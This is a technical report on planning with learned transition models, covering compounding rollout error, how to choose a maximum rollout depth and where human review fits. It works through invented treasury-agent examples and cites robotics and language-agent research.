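# Human review of plans made with learned transition models, and who should approve rollout depth

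## What it means to plan with a learned transition model

An AI agent that plans with a learned transition model predicts where several courses of action would lead, compares the predicted outcomes, and starts on the course with the best one. The transition model is a program that takes the current state of the world and an action and predicts the next state. Engineers can write this program by hand when they know the rules exactly, as in chess. Nobody can write down the rules for a robot arm in a cluttered kitchen, or for the cash of a company whose customers pay late, so in those cases engineers fit the model to records of what followed past actions.

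The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world and try out actions on them before acting. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 combined model learning, planning and acting in one loop. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) includes both in its history. Such models are now usually called "world models", but the team finds no consensus on what that term means. They discuss Fei-Fei Li's division of world models into renderers that generate pixels, simulators that predict state transitions, and planners that propose actions. "Transition model" is a narrower name for the simulators, which are the only kind that matters here.

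Planning with a learned transition model is useful for human oversight because the agent makes a plan before it acts, so a person can still stop it. Where actions could be harmful or irreversible, somebody has to decide which plans need a person's approval and how far ahead the agent may plan.

### The planning loop

Write s for the current state and a for an action. The learned model is p(s′|s,a), the probability it gives to each possible next state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. (Some models return a single best guess instead.) K is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The agent then works in a loop:

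1. It encodes its observations into an estimate of the current state s.
2. It proposes many candidate sequences of actions, each K actions long.
3. It rolls each candidate forward. The model predicts the state after the first action, that prediction goes back into the model together with the second action, and so on, K times.
4. It scores the imagined states.
5. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, or the first few.
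6. It observes what really happened and begins again.

The imagined sequence in step 3 is called a rollout (unrelated to a product release), and K is its rollout depth. A rollout draws ŝ₁ from p(·|s,a₁), then ŝ₂ from p(·|ŝ₁,a₂), and so on to ŝ_K. The first prediction starts from an observed state, but each later one starts from the previous prediction, so mistakes carry forward and tend to grow. This is known as compounding error.

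An early and clear example is PlaNet, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. PlaNet controlled simulated bodies from camera images alone. Its planner drew candidate action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, added up the rewards predicted along each, refit the distribution to the best candidates, and repeated. This search, called the cross-entropy method, evaluated thousands of sequences at every time step. The agent then carried out one action, took in the next image, and restarted the search from scratch.

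Scoring deserves more attention from reviewers than it usually gets, because a planner can only avoid harms that affect its score. PlaNet summed rewards over the whole rollout. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot-arm system from Meta, the planner instead gets a picture of the goal and minimises the distance between the encoded picture and the predicted state after the last step. That score doesn't penalise a plan for passing through a bad state on the way to a good one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form in which the model also predicts a safety cost at each step, separate from reward.

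### A treasury agent, and four quantities to keep apart

A hypothetical treasury agent plans a company's transfers between accounts hour by hour. The figures in this example are also invented. The agent's state is the hour of the week and the balances of three accounts: an operating account, a payroll account, and a deposit account that pays better interest but requires 24 hours' notice for withdrawals. Its action each hour is to make a transfer or do nothing. A transfer settles within the hour, and nobody can recall it afterward. The company fitted the transition model to two years of its own ledger. The model predicts the next hour's balances, accounting for customers' receipts and the payroll run. The score is interest earned, with a heavy penalty for any hour in which a predicted balance falls below €100,000.

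Four numbers describe how far such an agent reaches, and people mix them up easily because all four can come in hours.

| Quantity | What it counts | Treasury agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout depth, K | Imagined steps in one rollout | 6 |
| Execution length | Real steps the agent carries out before it observes the world and plans again | 1 |
| Run length | Time, or real actions, without a person intervening | 24 hours |
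| Consequence horizon | Steps until the effects that matter for safety or cost can appear | At least 20 |

Run length and rollout depth were separate in the robot experiments. For pick-and-place tasks, *V-JEPA 2* gave the planner three goal pictures in turn. The robot spent 4 time steps working toward a picture of the grasped object, 10 toward one of the object near its destination, and 4 toward one of the final position. It took 18 real actions in all, with a new plan before each one and an automatic switch between pictures. A deeper rollout would not have made the run longer. Likewise, a cap on depth doesn't limit how long an agent can run unattended, since one that looks a single step ahead can run for a month.

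Execution length was one in those experiments, but it can be longer. The planner in *Self-Consistent Trajectory Autoencoder* (2018) simulates different series of T-step segments, picks the best series, and carries out its first segment before planning again. In a hypothetical plan of five 10-step segments, the rollout depth is 50 and the execution length is 10. The agent keeps to its chosen segment for those 10 steps, even if conditions change.

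Unlike the others, the consequence horizon is a property of the task, so engineers can't set it in the agent's configuration. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) sorts its simulated robot tasks along these lines. In some, such as reaching a position in open space, the arm succeeds by moving toward the goal at every step, so one-step planning is enough. In others, a kitchen appliance is in the way and the arm has to move around it first, but a one-step planner can't predict that the detour will help. Those tasks required longer plans, but longer plans alone weren't enough. With models below 300 million parameters, the arm typically still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

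Notation varies between papers, which causes confusion. Zholus and colleagues use H for planning depth and K for the number of steps over which they train the model on its own predictions (2 in one recipe, 10 in another). Hafner and colleagues also use H for depth, but use K for the number of top candidates the search keeps. In this report, K always means rollout depth. The largest K the agent may use is its depth cap, and the treasury agent always plans to its cap of 6.

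### Agents with a depth setting and agents without one

The robots above use model-predictive control, which is what engineers call the loop of planning, acting and replanning. K is a number in the robots' code, and a programmer can limit it. A programmer can also limit the depth of a tree search, in which the planner grows a branching tree of imagined states and extends the promising branches. The depth is the length of the longest branch.

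Language agents, which are large language models that browse websites, call software tools or operate a computer, can work the same way if they can call a separate transition model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a text description of the resulting state, such as the page a click would open. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the k-step version for computer-use agents. The agent proposes a few candidate actions. For each one, the transition model predicts the next screen, then a plausible next action, then the screen after that, up to k steps. A scoring step ranks the predicted sequences, and the agent carries out one real action and observes the result.

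A system can produce those k steps in two ways, and the choice affects how reliably a cap can be enforced. Earlier systems made a separate model call for each step, so ordinary code could count the calls and stop at the cap. Mei and colleagues have the language model write out the whole imagined future in a single chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. This needs far fewer calls. They still varied the depth from 1 to 4, but a limit on the number of steps within one text presumably holds only as well as the language model follows its instructions.

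Some agents have no separate transition model. Li and colleagues describe systems such as Dyna-Think, which learn to predict the results of candidate actions within their own reasoning and then commit to the most promising one. The transition model is implicit in the same weights that produce the rest of the agent's behavior. Such an agent may reason two steps ahead or twenty, and it has no K for anyone to approve, which makes depth caps hard to apply in practice. Engineers train other agents on imagined experience before deployment. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) may never query the model once it is in service, although it can retain the model's biases. In that case, too, there is no rollout depth to cap at run time.

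Even an explicit model guarantees little if the agent is free to ignore it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models a simulator as an optional tool. At each step, the agent could either act for real or try the action in the simulator first. Some agents used the simulator in under 1% of cases. In the game and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, not a learned model, so the study is evidence about whether agents consult forecasts but says little about how good learned forecasts are. A cap on rollout depth still allows an agent to skip simulation entirely. A designer who wants a forecast behind every transfer has to require one, as Qian and colleagues did in a separate condition that instructed agents to simulate before they acted.

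### Models that choose and models that check

In the planning loop, the transition model drives the choice of action. It can also play a smaller role, which Li and colleagues call the verifier. The agent proposes an action by its ordinary means, the model predicts the consequence, and a judge uses that prediction to approve the action or hold it back. Some verifiers evaluate one action at a time, some rank several candidates, and some return all the candidates for rewriting when none reaches a confidence threshold. Most verifiers in their survey predict one step ahead. FOREAGENT uses no rollout to predict which of two machine-learning solutions will perform better, and the survey lists its depth as 0.

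Planners and verifiers fail differently. A planner that searches thousands of sequences for the highest score will tend to find ones the model overrates, which Wang and colleagues describe as optimisation favouring over-optimistic predictions. A verifier that judges only a handful of proposals is much less prone to this problem, though it can still pass a bad action or block a good one. A verifier that sends proposals back until one passes acts partly as a planner, because the agent is then searching for a proposal that passes the model's check.

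According to Wang and colleagues, the value of a model's evaluation depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. In their experiments, Mei and colleagues used a single language model both to propose actions and as the transition model. This is a sensible way to save resources in a benchmark, but in a treasury, one error about how payroll works could lead the model to propose a bad transfer and then approve it.

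### Two decisions that need an approver

It is 09:00 on Tuesday at an invented company. The operating account holds €200,000 and the payroll account €600,000. The payroll run will take out €550,000 at 05:00 on Wednesday, 20 hours from now. The agent compares candidate plans by their predicted results over the next six hours. It chooses to move €400,000 from payroll to the deposit account now, then make no transfers until the afternoon. At an assumed interest advantage of 3% a year, the move earns about €8 over the six hours. No predicted balance falls below €100,000, so the agent rates the plan above doing nothing.

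It also leaves the payroll account €350,000 short on Wednesday morning. The operating account can't cover the gap, and the deposit account won't return money before 09:00. Hourly replanning doesn't help, because the payroll run falls within the six-hour rollouts only from 23:00 on Tuesday, long after the transfer has settled.

One chance to stop this is plan review, in which a person approves or rejects the whole proposed sequence before the agent carries out any of it. The treasurer reviewing the plan sees six hours of predicted balances, all of them healthy. She will probably sign if she goes by the forecast, but she will refuse if she remembers that tomorrow is payday. With an execution length of one, the agent drops the remaining five hours of the plan at 10:00 and makes a new one, so in practice her approval covers only one transfer.

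The other chance came months earlier, when somebody set the depth cap at 6. That person never saw this plan. Their decision applied to all 8,760 plans the agent produces in a year, and it kept Wednesday's wages out of every forecast made on Tuesday morning. A cap of 20 would have included the payroll run in the 09:00 rollouts, but the agent would then have relied on predictions with 20 steps of compounding error. The treasurer can't make that trade-off when she reviews a plan, however carefully she reads it, because the cap has already fixed how far ahead the forecast goes.

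## How prediction errors grow with depth, and what short plans miss

The accuracy the treasury agent would lose by planning 20 steps ahead instead of 6 depends on the size of its model's single-step error and on how much an error in one predicted state affects the next prediction.

### A bound on compounding error

Let e be the largest error the model makes in one step when it starts from the correct state. Let L be the model's sensitivity: if two starting states differ by some distance, its predictions from them, for the same action, differ by at most L times that distance. Write E_k for the error after k steps. The next prediction starts from a state that is already off by E_k, which contributes at most L × E_k, and the model then adds a new mistake of at most e. So

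E_(k+1) ≤ L × E_k + e.

If the agent observes its starting state correctly, E_0 is zero. The error is then at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. Adding up this series for a rollout of depth K gives

E_K ≤ e(L^K − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but the series is simply K × e. Here is the bound for e = 1:

| Sensitivity L | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
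|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

When L is below 1, earlier errors shrink at each step, and the total never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 5 in the bottom row. When L is above 1, earlier errors grow at each step, and the earliest ones soon make up most of the total.

For a bank balance, L is roughly 1, because a forecast that is €1,000 too high at noon is still €1,000 too high at midnight if nothing corrects it. Suppose the treasury model adds an error of at most €3,000 each hour (an invented figure, like the others in this example). Its six-hour forecast is off by at most €18,000 and its 20-hour forecast by at most €60,000. With L = 1.2 and the same hourly error, the limits would be about €30,000 after six hours and €560,000 after 20.

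Both inputs are easy to underestimate. The bound uses the largest one-step error over all the states the rollout passes through, but engineers usually report an average over test data. L can also be higher for a whole model than for any of its parts. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives the bound for models whose state is a network, such as one of connected software agents and tools. Some of these models also predict how the connections change, so an error about a tool can cause an error about a connection, and vice versa.

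In a made-up case, errors about tools shrink to 0.9 of their size at each step, errors about connections do the same, and 0.2 of each error is added to the other kind. If both errors start at 1, both are 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 after one step, and they keep growing by 10% a step. An engineer who tested the two parts separately would have concluded that errors shrink toward zero.

The actual error can be far lower than the bound. In simulations with fixed networks of 50 nodes, Song and Cai estimated a sensitivity of about 8.7 even for the simplest network, a chain. Over 32 steps, that would allow an error more than 10²⁹ times the one-step error. The measured errors stayed tiny, and for five of the six model types, the median error was lower after 32 steps than after one, apparently because disturbances in these simulated systems fade quickly. A small bound is therefore reassuring, but when the bound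 is large, someone has to measure the error to know whether the rollout is bad.

### A model can be better at three steps and worse at ten

*HaM-World* (2026) introduces a transition model of the same name, with a memory of past observations and a state partly organised by an energy-like function borrowed from physics. Its experiments compare it with TD-MPC2, an established planning agent, on simulated control tasks. Both had 100,000 steps of interaction with each task, and the results average three training runs. To measure rollout error, the researchers started each model from a recorded state, fed it a sequence of actions with no further observations, and compared its last predicted state with the encoding of what really happened. These are the squared errors on the Finger task, in which a simulated finger spins an object:

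| Steps ahead | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HaM-World* | 0.72 | 1.43 | 2.53 | 4.30 | 7.70 | 11.55 |
| TD-MPC2 | 3.48 | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.67 | 3.78 | 3.90 |

At 3 steps, HaM-World's prediction error is about a fifth of TD-MPC2's. At 10 steps it is higher than TD-MPC2's, and at 20 it is three times as high. HaM-World's error overtakes TD-MPC2's at 7 steps on the Reacher task, 15 on Cheetah and 20 on Cartpole.

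These error levels are only loosely comparable, because one model encodes states with 48 numbers and the other with 128, and the researchers appear to have summed the errors within each encoding. The growth within each row is safer to interpret. From 3 steps to 20, HaM-World's squared error rises sixteenfold, so the typical distance is about four times as large, while TD-MPC2's squared error rises by 12%. A company that chose between the models on three-step accuracy would learn very little about how either behaves at 15 steps.

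### Why search favours the model's optimistic mistakes

Planners that add up the predicted reward at every step, as PlaNet does, also add up the errors. With L = 1, the state after k steps can be off by k × e, so the total reward over K steps can be off by an amount proportional to 1 + 2 + … + K, or roughly K²/2. Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the possible error in the total.

Song and Cai turn this into a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses by following the plan its model ranks highest when another plan is better. Their formula includes a discount on future rewards and a growth rate for errors. If both equal 1, the part that depends on depth K reduces to K(K − 1)/2, which is 10 at K = 5, 45 at K = 10 and 190 at K = 20. Discounting makes this part smaller, and a growth rate above 1 makes it larger. The bound also contains a factor of two, because the model can both overestimate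 the reward of the chosen plan and underestimate the reward of the best one.

These errors do more damage because a search for the highest score tends to pick plans that the model overrates. The effect can be large even when the model is unbiased across all plans. If 1,000 plans are equally good and their scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, the highest-scoring plan will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. With ten plans, the figure is about 1.5.

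Depth makes this worse because scoring errors are larger and there are more sequences that the model might overrate. If the treasury agent had ten possible actions each hour, it would have a million possible six-hour plans and 10²⁰ possible 20-hour plans. No planner scores them all, but a search like PlaNet's keeps moving toward plans that score well, including those the model overrates.

*HaM-World* tested how often scoring errors change which plan is chosen. Its model and TD-MPC2 scored the same 64 action sequences from each of 600 simulator states, and the simulator then showed which sequence was best. HaM-World ranked the best sequence first in 33% of cases and TD-MPC2 in 15%, while guessing would give under 2%. The average reward lost by taking the top-ranked sequence was about half as large for HaM-World as for TD-MPC2. Even the better model's top choice was therefore wrong in most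 cases, although the test didn't measure how far each model overrated the plans it chose.

### Forecasts that leave out other people

Plans also look too good when the forecast leaves out what other people will do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, tested language models as transition models for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players write their orders in secret, and the rules then resolve them all together. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on games between people to predict the next board.

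When the model had every player's orders, it predicted the whole board correctly 65.1% of the time. When it had only one player's orders, which is all a planning agent would have, it was correct 20.8% of the time. In the phases where units move and fight, having only one player's orders lowered accuracy from 30.8% to 1.8%. A crude rule that carries out that player's orders and leaves everyone else inactive scored 1.9%.

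Diplomacy allows a direct check on imagined plans because a rules engine can work out the true result of any set of orders, including orders nobody gave. Ni and colleagues report that errors accumulated over multi-step rollouts and that the models overestimated the success of plans. They trace both problems to the unknown actions of the other players. For example, a forecast in which the opponents stand still will make most attacks look promising. Larger models and longer game histories did little to narrow the gap between predicted and true results.

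In tests on Polymarket, a market for bets on future events, language models without fine-tuning overestimated the chance that a price would stay the same, and the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. A treasury faces similar problems when customers pay late or banks change their terms. A long forecast built on the unstated assumption that customers and banks will behave as usual could make a risky transfer look safe.

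Language agents can also start from a false state. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, another 2026 paper, Song and Cai describe how a hallucinated fact can become embedded in a language agent's implicit transition model and influence its later decisions. In the bound, E_0 is then no longer zero, and the starting error contributes up to L^K × E_0 after K steps.

Replanning is a weaker remedy for a language agent than for a robot, because the agent may carry its own earlier text into the next plan, while a robot's next camera image overwrites its previous estimate. If a treasury agent's notes wrongly state that someone has already given the 24 hours' notice for a withdrawal, the agent will keep planning around money that isn't coming. To address this, Song and Cai pair the language agent with a small, separate transition model and keep the agent's imagined steps consistent with that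 model's predictions. In four planning benchmarks, this improved task success and reduced the spread of hallucinated states.

### When the important result lies beyond the rollout

A low depth cap avoids much of this compounding error but leaves out everything after the last imagined step. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studied the effect on a simulated robot arm that opens doors, closes drawers and moves objects. An expert controller needed 16 to 53 steps to finish these tasks. The planner usually looked five steps ahead and scored each rollout by how close any of its imagined states came to a target.

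In the most informative experiment, the researchers eliminated prediction error by letting the planner use the simulator itself in place of the learned model. With five-step rollouts, the arm succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead and in 41% when it was 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% of episodes at the longer distance, so a more accurate model could hardly have helped there.

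The problem was how the plans were scored. Like the arm that had to get around a kitchen appliance, the gripper may have to move away from its target first, and a five-step rollout may end before that move helps it get closer. Other candidates end up about equally far from a distant target, so the planner has little basis for choosing between them. In one drawer-closing test with the target 20 steps away, the five-step score ranked the expert's actions below most random ones. With a 20-step rollout, the score ranked them above all 100 random alternatives.

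Alrasheed and colleagues tried several other remedies. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but did not extend the distance over which the planner could rank actions reliably. Training the model on its own predictions over five steps, instead of one, extended that distance from five steps to ten. Training over 20 steps did not extend it further. On three tasks that the planner kept failing, a search with ten times as many candidates still failed all 60 episodes.

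Longer rollouts did help. In 16 tasks with 20 episodes each, the planner received a picture of the finished task and used the learned model. The researchers varied both the rollout depth and whether the planner got new observations along the way:

| Rollout depth | Success with only the first observation | Success with a new observation at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 30% |
| 30 | 36% | 52% |

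The 30-step planner used six times as much computation, but with new observations it still reached 47% when the researchers held computation equal. The table also shows that replanning from new observations helped less with short rollouts, adding 7 percentage points at depth 5 and 16 at depth 30. An observation corrects the agent's estimate of where it is now, but the next five-step rollout still ends long before the task does.

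Short rollouts worked only when the researchers replaced the final picture with a series of targets, each five steps ahead. The five-step planner then succeeded in 76% of episodes. But those targets came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which an agent facing a new task wouldn't normally have.

Greater depth did not help on every task. Success at closing a door without new observations fell from 85% to 35% when the rollout went from 5 steps to 30. When the goal image showed a different arrangement of the same objects, seven tasks improved with depth and five got worse. All the control experiments were in simulation. With recordings from real robots, the researchers could test only how well the models ranked actions, and the rankings were reliable no further ahead than in simulation.

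A robot that can't reach a drawer fails visibly, but harm that occurs after a rollout ends is harder to notice. The treasury agent's six-hour forecast is accurate to within €18,000 but leaves out Wednesday's €350,000 payroll shortfall. A 20-hour forecast could be off by €60,000, but it would be much safer here because it would still show a shortfall of at least €290,000, and the agent would reject the transfer.

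That conclusion depends on the invented sensitivity of 1. With L = 1.2, the error after 20 hours could reach €560,000, enough to turn the shortfall into a predicted balance of €210,000. The agent would then predict no shortfall at either depth. Whether a rollout reveals a harm depends on how large the error is at that time compared with the harm, so knowing only the depth or only the error is not enough.

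### A safe depth belongs to one model on one task

Some planners partly make up for short rollouts by adding an estimate of the rewards after the last step. The planner in *HaM-World* does this, which may help explain why it can work well with only six steps while the robot arm often couldn't with five. But such an estimate is learned from past experience and reflects only what the reward measured. If the company has paid every payroll in full for two years, its ledger doesn't show what missing one costs, and an estimate learned from that ledger could easily leave that cost out.

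The same study also varied the depth directly. The researchers kept the trained models fixed, replanned after every real step, and changed only how far ahead the planner looked. Higher returns are better:

| Task | Return at depth 6 | Best depth found | Return at best depth | Return at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
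| Finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

Planning 20 steps ahead cut the return by 86% on Finger but did slightly better than the original setting on Cartpole. The study attributes the losses to compounding error. A planner that exploits the model's mistakes would produce the same pattern. A weaker search would too, to some extent, since the planner had the same number of candidates to cover much longer sequences. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

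Rollout error alone would not have predicted the loss of return. At 20 steps, *HaM-World* had a larger prediction error on Reacher (14.05) than on Finger (11.55), yet return on Reacher fell by only 16%. An engineer checking whether a depth is safe has to test the whole planner at that depth, on the task it will perform, as well as the model's predictions.

A low cap limits compounding error, but it can also leave out the one consequence that should have stopped the plan, so it is not a cautious default. A company also can't rely on a cap that worked elsewhere, since the best depth in these tests ranged from 6 to 14 across four fairly simple tasks with the same model design. Retraining the model can change both e and L, and a new type of account or transfer can move the harm to a later hour. After either change, the old test results no longer show that the cap is safe.

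## How to set the maximum rollout depth

Engineers can set a depth cap by measuring the model and the planner on the task itself, in seven steps:

1. State the consequence horizon of the agent's actions.
2. Replay real past trajectories and measure, at each depth, the model's error in the quantity that matters for safety.
3. Fix the largest error the organisation can tolerate.
4. Take the greatest depth at which a high percentile of the error stays within that tolerance.
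5. Run the whole planner at that depth and at nearby depths, and compare the results.
6. Write down the conditions under which the cap holds.
7. Measure again after any change to the model, the data or the environment.

This example also uses an invented company and invented figures. The company is larger than the earlier one and keeps its accounts in dollars. Its agent also plans transfers hour by hour, but withdrawals from its deposit account take 12 hours.

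### Working out the consequence horizon

Suppose the agent moves money into the deposit account at 09:00. If it finds at its next planning step, at 10:00, that it needs the money, it can't get it back until 22:00. That is too late for a payment due at 21:00, so the 09:00 forecast has to reach 21:00, 12 hours ahead. The 10:00 forecast is early enough for a payment due at 22:00, as long as it also reaches 12 hours ahead. The consequence horizon is therefore 12 hours. By the same reasoning, it is 24 hours at the earlier company, whose deposit account needs 24 hours' notice, even though the payroll run that caused the trouble was only 20 hours away.

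Engineers should estimate how long an action's consequences last before they look at the model's accuracy. Otherwise, they may assume that the consequences end where the good predictions end. Some actions have consequences with no clear end. If the agent pays a fraudulent supplier, nobody may be able to recover the money, and the damage may take months to appear. A rollout in hourly steps will not cover that, so such payments need another safeguard whatever the maximum depth is.

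### Measuring the error that matters

To measure error at each depth, engineers pick a starting hour from months of the ledger that they kept out of training. They give the model the real balances at that hour and the transfers that staff made over the next 12 hours. The model predicts the balances for those 12 hours with no further information, and the engineers compare each prediction with the ledger. They repeat this for thousands of starting hours.

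The error to record is the largest amount by which the forecast exceeded the real balance in any one account, not the average error across all accounts. A forecast that is too high can leave the company unable to pay its staff, while one that is too low costs it a little interest. Wang and colleagues give the general reason, which is that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. A model could predict interest very well without tracking which account a large supplier draws on. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly calls for errors that stay bounded, calibrated and compatible with good decisions over the whole planning horizon, and does not treat a low one-step error as enough.

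A planner also needs the model to rank plans correctly. Alrasheed and colleagues ranked an expert's actions against random ones, and counted a distance to the target as reliable if, averaged over tasks, at most 10% of the random actions scored better than the expert's. A treasury could adapt this test by adding known disasters to the replayed days, such as a transfer that would have emptied the payroll account, and checking that the model ranks them near the bottom.

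The replays at the invented company give these errors:

| Hours ahead | 95th-percentile error | Within $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 4 | $70,000 | Yes |
| 8 | $180,000 | Yes |
| 12 | $400,000 | No |

The $200,000 is the company's cash buffer. The agent must reject any plan in which a predicted balance falls below it, so a forecast that is too high by less than $200,000 still leaves money in the account. The buffer is therefore the tolerance for forecast error. Of the four depths the engineers tested, 8 hours is the greatest at which the error stays within that tolerance, so the maximum rollout depth is 8 hours.

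The error must cross $200,000 between 8 and 12 hours. A straight line between the two measurements gives an error of $235,000 at 9 hours, and steady percentage growth gives about $220,000. Nine hours would therefore probably fail, but only a measurement can confirm that. Eight hours passes by just $20,000, and one large customer who pays erratically could add that much error.

When an error could mean a missed payroll, the 99th percentile or higher seems more sensible than the 95th. At the 95th, one forecast in 20 is off by more than the figure in the table, which is more than one a day with 24 plans a day. Most of those errors would be harmless if the accounts usually held far more than the buffer, but idle cash lowers the agent's score, so its search will tend to run balances down toward the limit.

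The ledger may have too few cases to estimate such a high percentile, though. Two years contain 1,460 separate 12-hour periods, so an estimate of the 99.9th percentile would depend on the one or two worst. Weekly payroll runs give only 104 cases, and the five worst largely determine their 95th percentile. Engineers should still calculate the percentile for payroll nights separately, because hundreds of quiet nights would otherwise hide a model's failures on these more important nights.

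### Testing the planner at nearby depths

Replay measures the model's error on transfers that staff made, but the agent will make different ones. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a transition model on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error grew as the policy moved away from the original, though more slowly when the model had more training data. The $180,000 error at 8 hours could therefore be an underestimate for the agent's own plans, even before its search starts to favour plans that the model overrates.

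The remedy is to run the planner itself. This is unusually easy for a treasury, because customers' payments hardly depend on which account the company keeps its cash in. Engineers can rerun past days with the real receipts and payments but with the agent's own transfers. They might run the agent at depths of 4, 6, 8 and 10 and record how often an account runs out of money, the lowest balance and the interest earned. A robot would need a simulator, or a trial in which mistakes do little harm.

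The company can use these results to lower the cap, but shouldn't use them to raise it. If the agent breaches its buffer less often at 6 hours than at 8, the company has good reason to choose 6, as long as it also deals with the two extra hours the forecast leaves out. If 10 hours looks better than 8, the engineers should go back and measure the error at 10, because a run of good days doesn't make up for a measured error larger than the buffer.

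### Conditions, and when to measure again

A test supports a depth cap of 8 only under the conditions tested, so the record should name the model version, the dates of its training data, the accounts, the largest transfer, the buffer, the execution length and the number of candidate plans in the search. A larger search is more likely to find a plan that the model overrates, so a tenfold increase in candidates calls for new closed-loop tests even if the model stays the same.

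The maximum depth is counted in steps, so it's easy to forget that how far ahead the agent looks also depends on the length of a step. In the experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues, one planning step covered two actions in the simulator. If the treasury's engineers shortened the agent's step from an hour to 15 minutes and kept the cap at 8 steps, the agent would look two hours ahead instead of eight.

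The company should repeat the measurement after retraining the model or when it starts using a new bank or type of account. Other changes happen without anyone noticing, so it should also log every forecast and compare it with the ledger 8 hours later. It should expect about 5% of the errors to exceed $180,000. If the share rises to 10% over a month, the cap is probably no longer valid. Suspending transfers into the deposit account in the meantime would be safer than lowering the cap, because a lower cap would leave out more of the 12 hours that matter.

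### When the cap falls short of the consequence horizon

The agent can look 8 hours ahead, but its transfers can cause harm for 12. The company has four ways to deal with hours 9 to 12, and it can combine them.

The company can hold a larger reserve. A $400,000 buffer just covers the 12-hour error, so the cap can rise to 12 if the closed-loop tests also go well. At an assumed 3% interest, keeping an extra $200,000 in the operating account costs about $6,000 a year. Unlike relaxing the tolerance on paper, this adds real money to cover the error. The company could also add a rule in ordinary code that keeps enough in each account for the next 12 hours of scheduled payments. That rule works without a forecast, but it doesn't cover unscheduled payments.

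A plan can be split into smaller, reversible stages. For example, a deposit account that returned money within 8 hours would shorten the consequence horizon to match the cap. Robotics provides some evidence for planning in stages, since the five-step planner of Alrasheed and colleagues did far better when its targets were five steps apart. The nearby targets weren't enough by themselves, because in an earlier comparison the planner succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes with the same targets and an untrained model. When the stages are transfers of money, their total also needs a limit, because four transfers of $100,000 lock away as much as one of $400,000.

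It can improve the model, but the 12-hour error would have to fall by half. A much larger predictor didn't extend the useful range in the robot experiments. For a treasury, better inputs such as invoice due dates and the bank's calendar seem more promising.

Finally, a person can judge what the forecast leaves out. The treasurer could check hours 9 to 12, which the 8-hour forecast doesn't cover, against the payment calendar before any transfer into the deposit account. Her check helps only if she has information that the model lacks.

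The reserve and the payments rule look like the best start for this company. They work at night, and $6,000 a year is probably less than the cost of having a treasurer check every transfer.

### Stopping a rollout before it reaches the cap

A fixed cap sets the same maximum depth for a quiet Sunday as for the last day of the quarter. Researchers have looked for ways to vary depth with the situation, mostly for agents that train a policy on imagined rollouts before deployment. Their results apply only partly to agents that plan at run time.

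An influential early method was MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019. Earlier methods often started imagined rollouts at the beginning of a task, so covering a long task required a long rollout. MBPO branches off many short rollouts from states that the agent has really visited. Its analysis gives a lower limit on the true return of a new policy. With K for rollout depth, the limit is the return under the branched rollouts minus

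2r_max × [γ^(K+1)ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^K + 2)ε_π/(1−γ) + K(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)].

Here r_max is the largest reward, γ is the discount on future rewards (between 0 and 1), ε_m is the model's error on the old policy's data, and ε_π is how far the new policy departs from the old one. Going from K to K + 1 reduces the sum of the first two terms by γ^K × ε_π/(1−γ), but it increases the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ). Since γ^K is never more than 1, the increase is always larger than the reduction. Taken literally, the formula implies that the best depth is K = 0, which means not using the model at all.

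Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic, because their measurements showed that models generalised fairly well to new policies. They derived another version using the model's error under the new policy, ε_m′. In this version, an extra step helps as long as ε_m′ is less than γ^K × ε_π. With made-up values of γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best depth is 0 if ε_m′ is 0.1, 11 if it is 0.09, and 69 if it is 0.05. The formula is good for explaining the trade-off, but it is far too sensitive to ε_m′ to be used for setting a cap.

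Short rollouts worked well. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the depth from 1 to 15 during training, and a constant depth of 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them produced a worse policy than training on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate to be useful.

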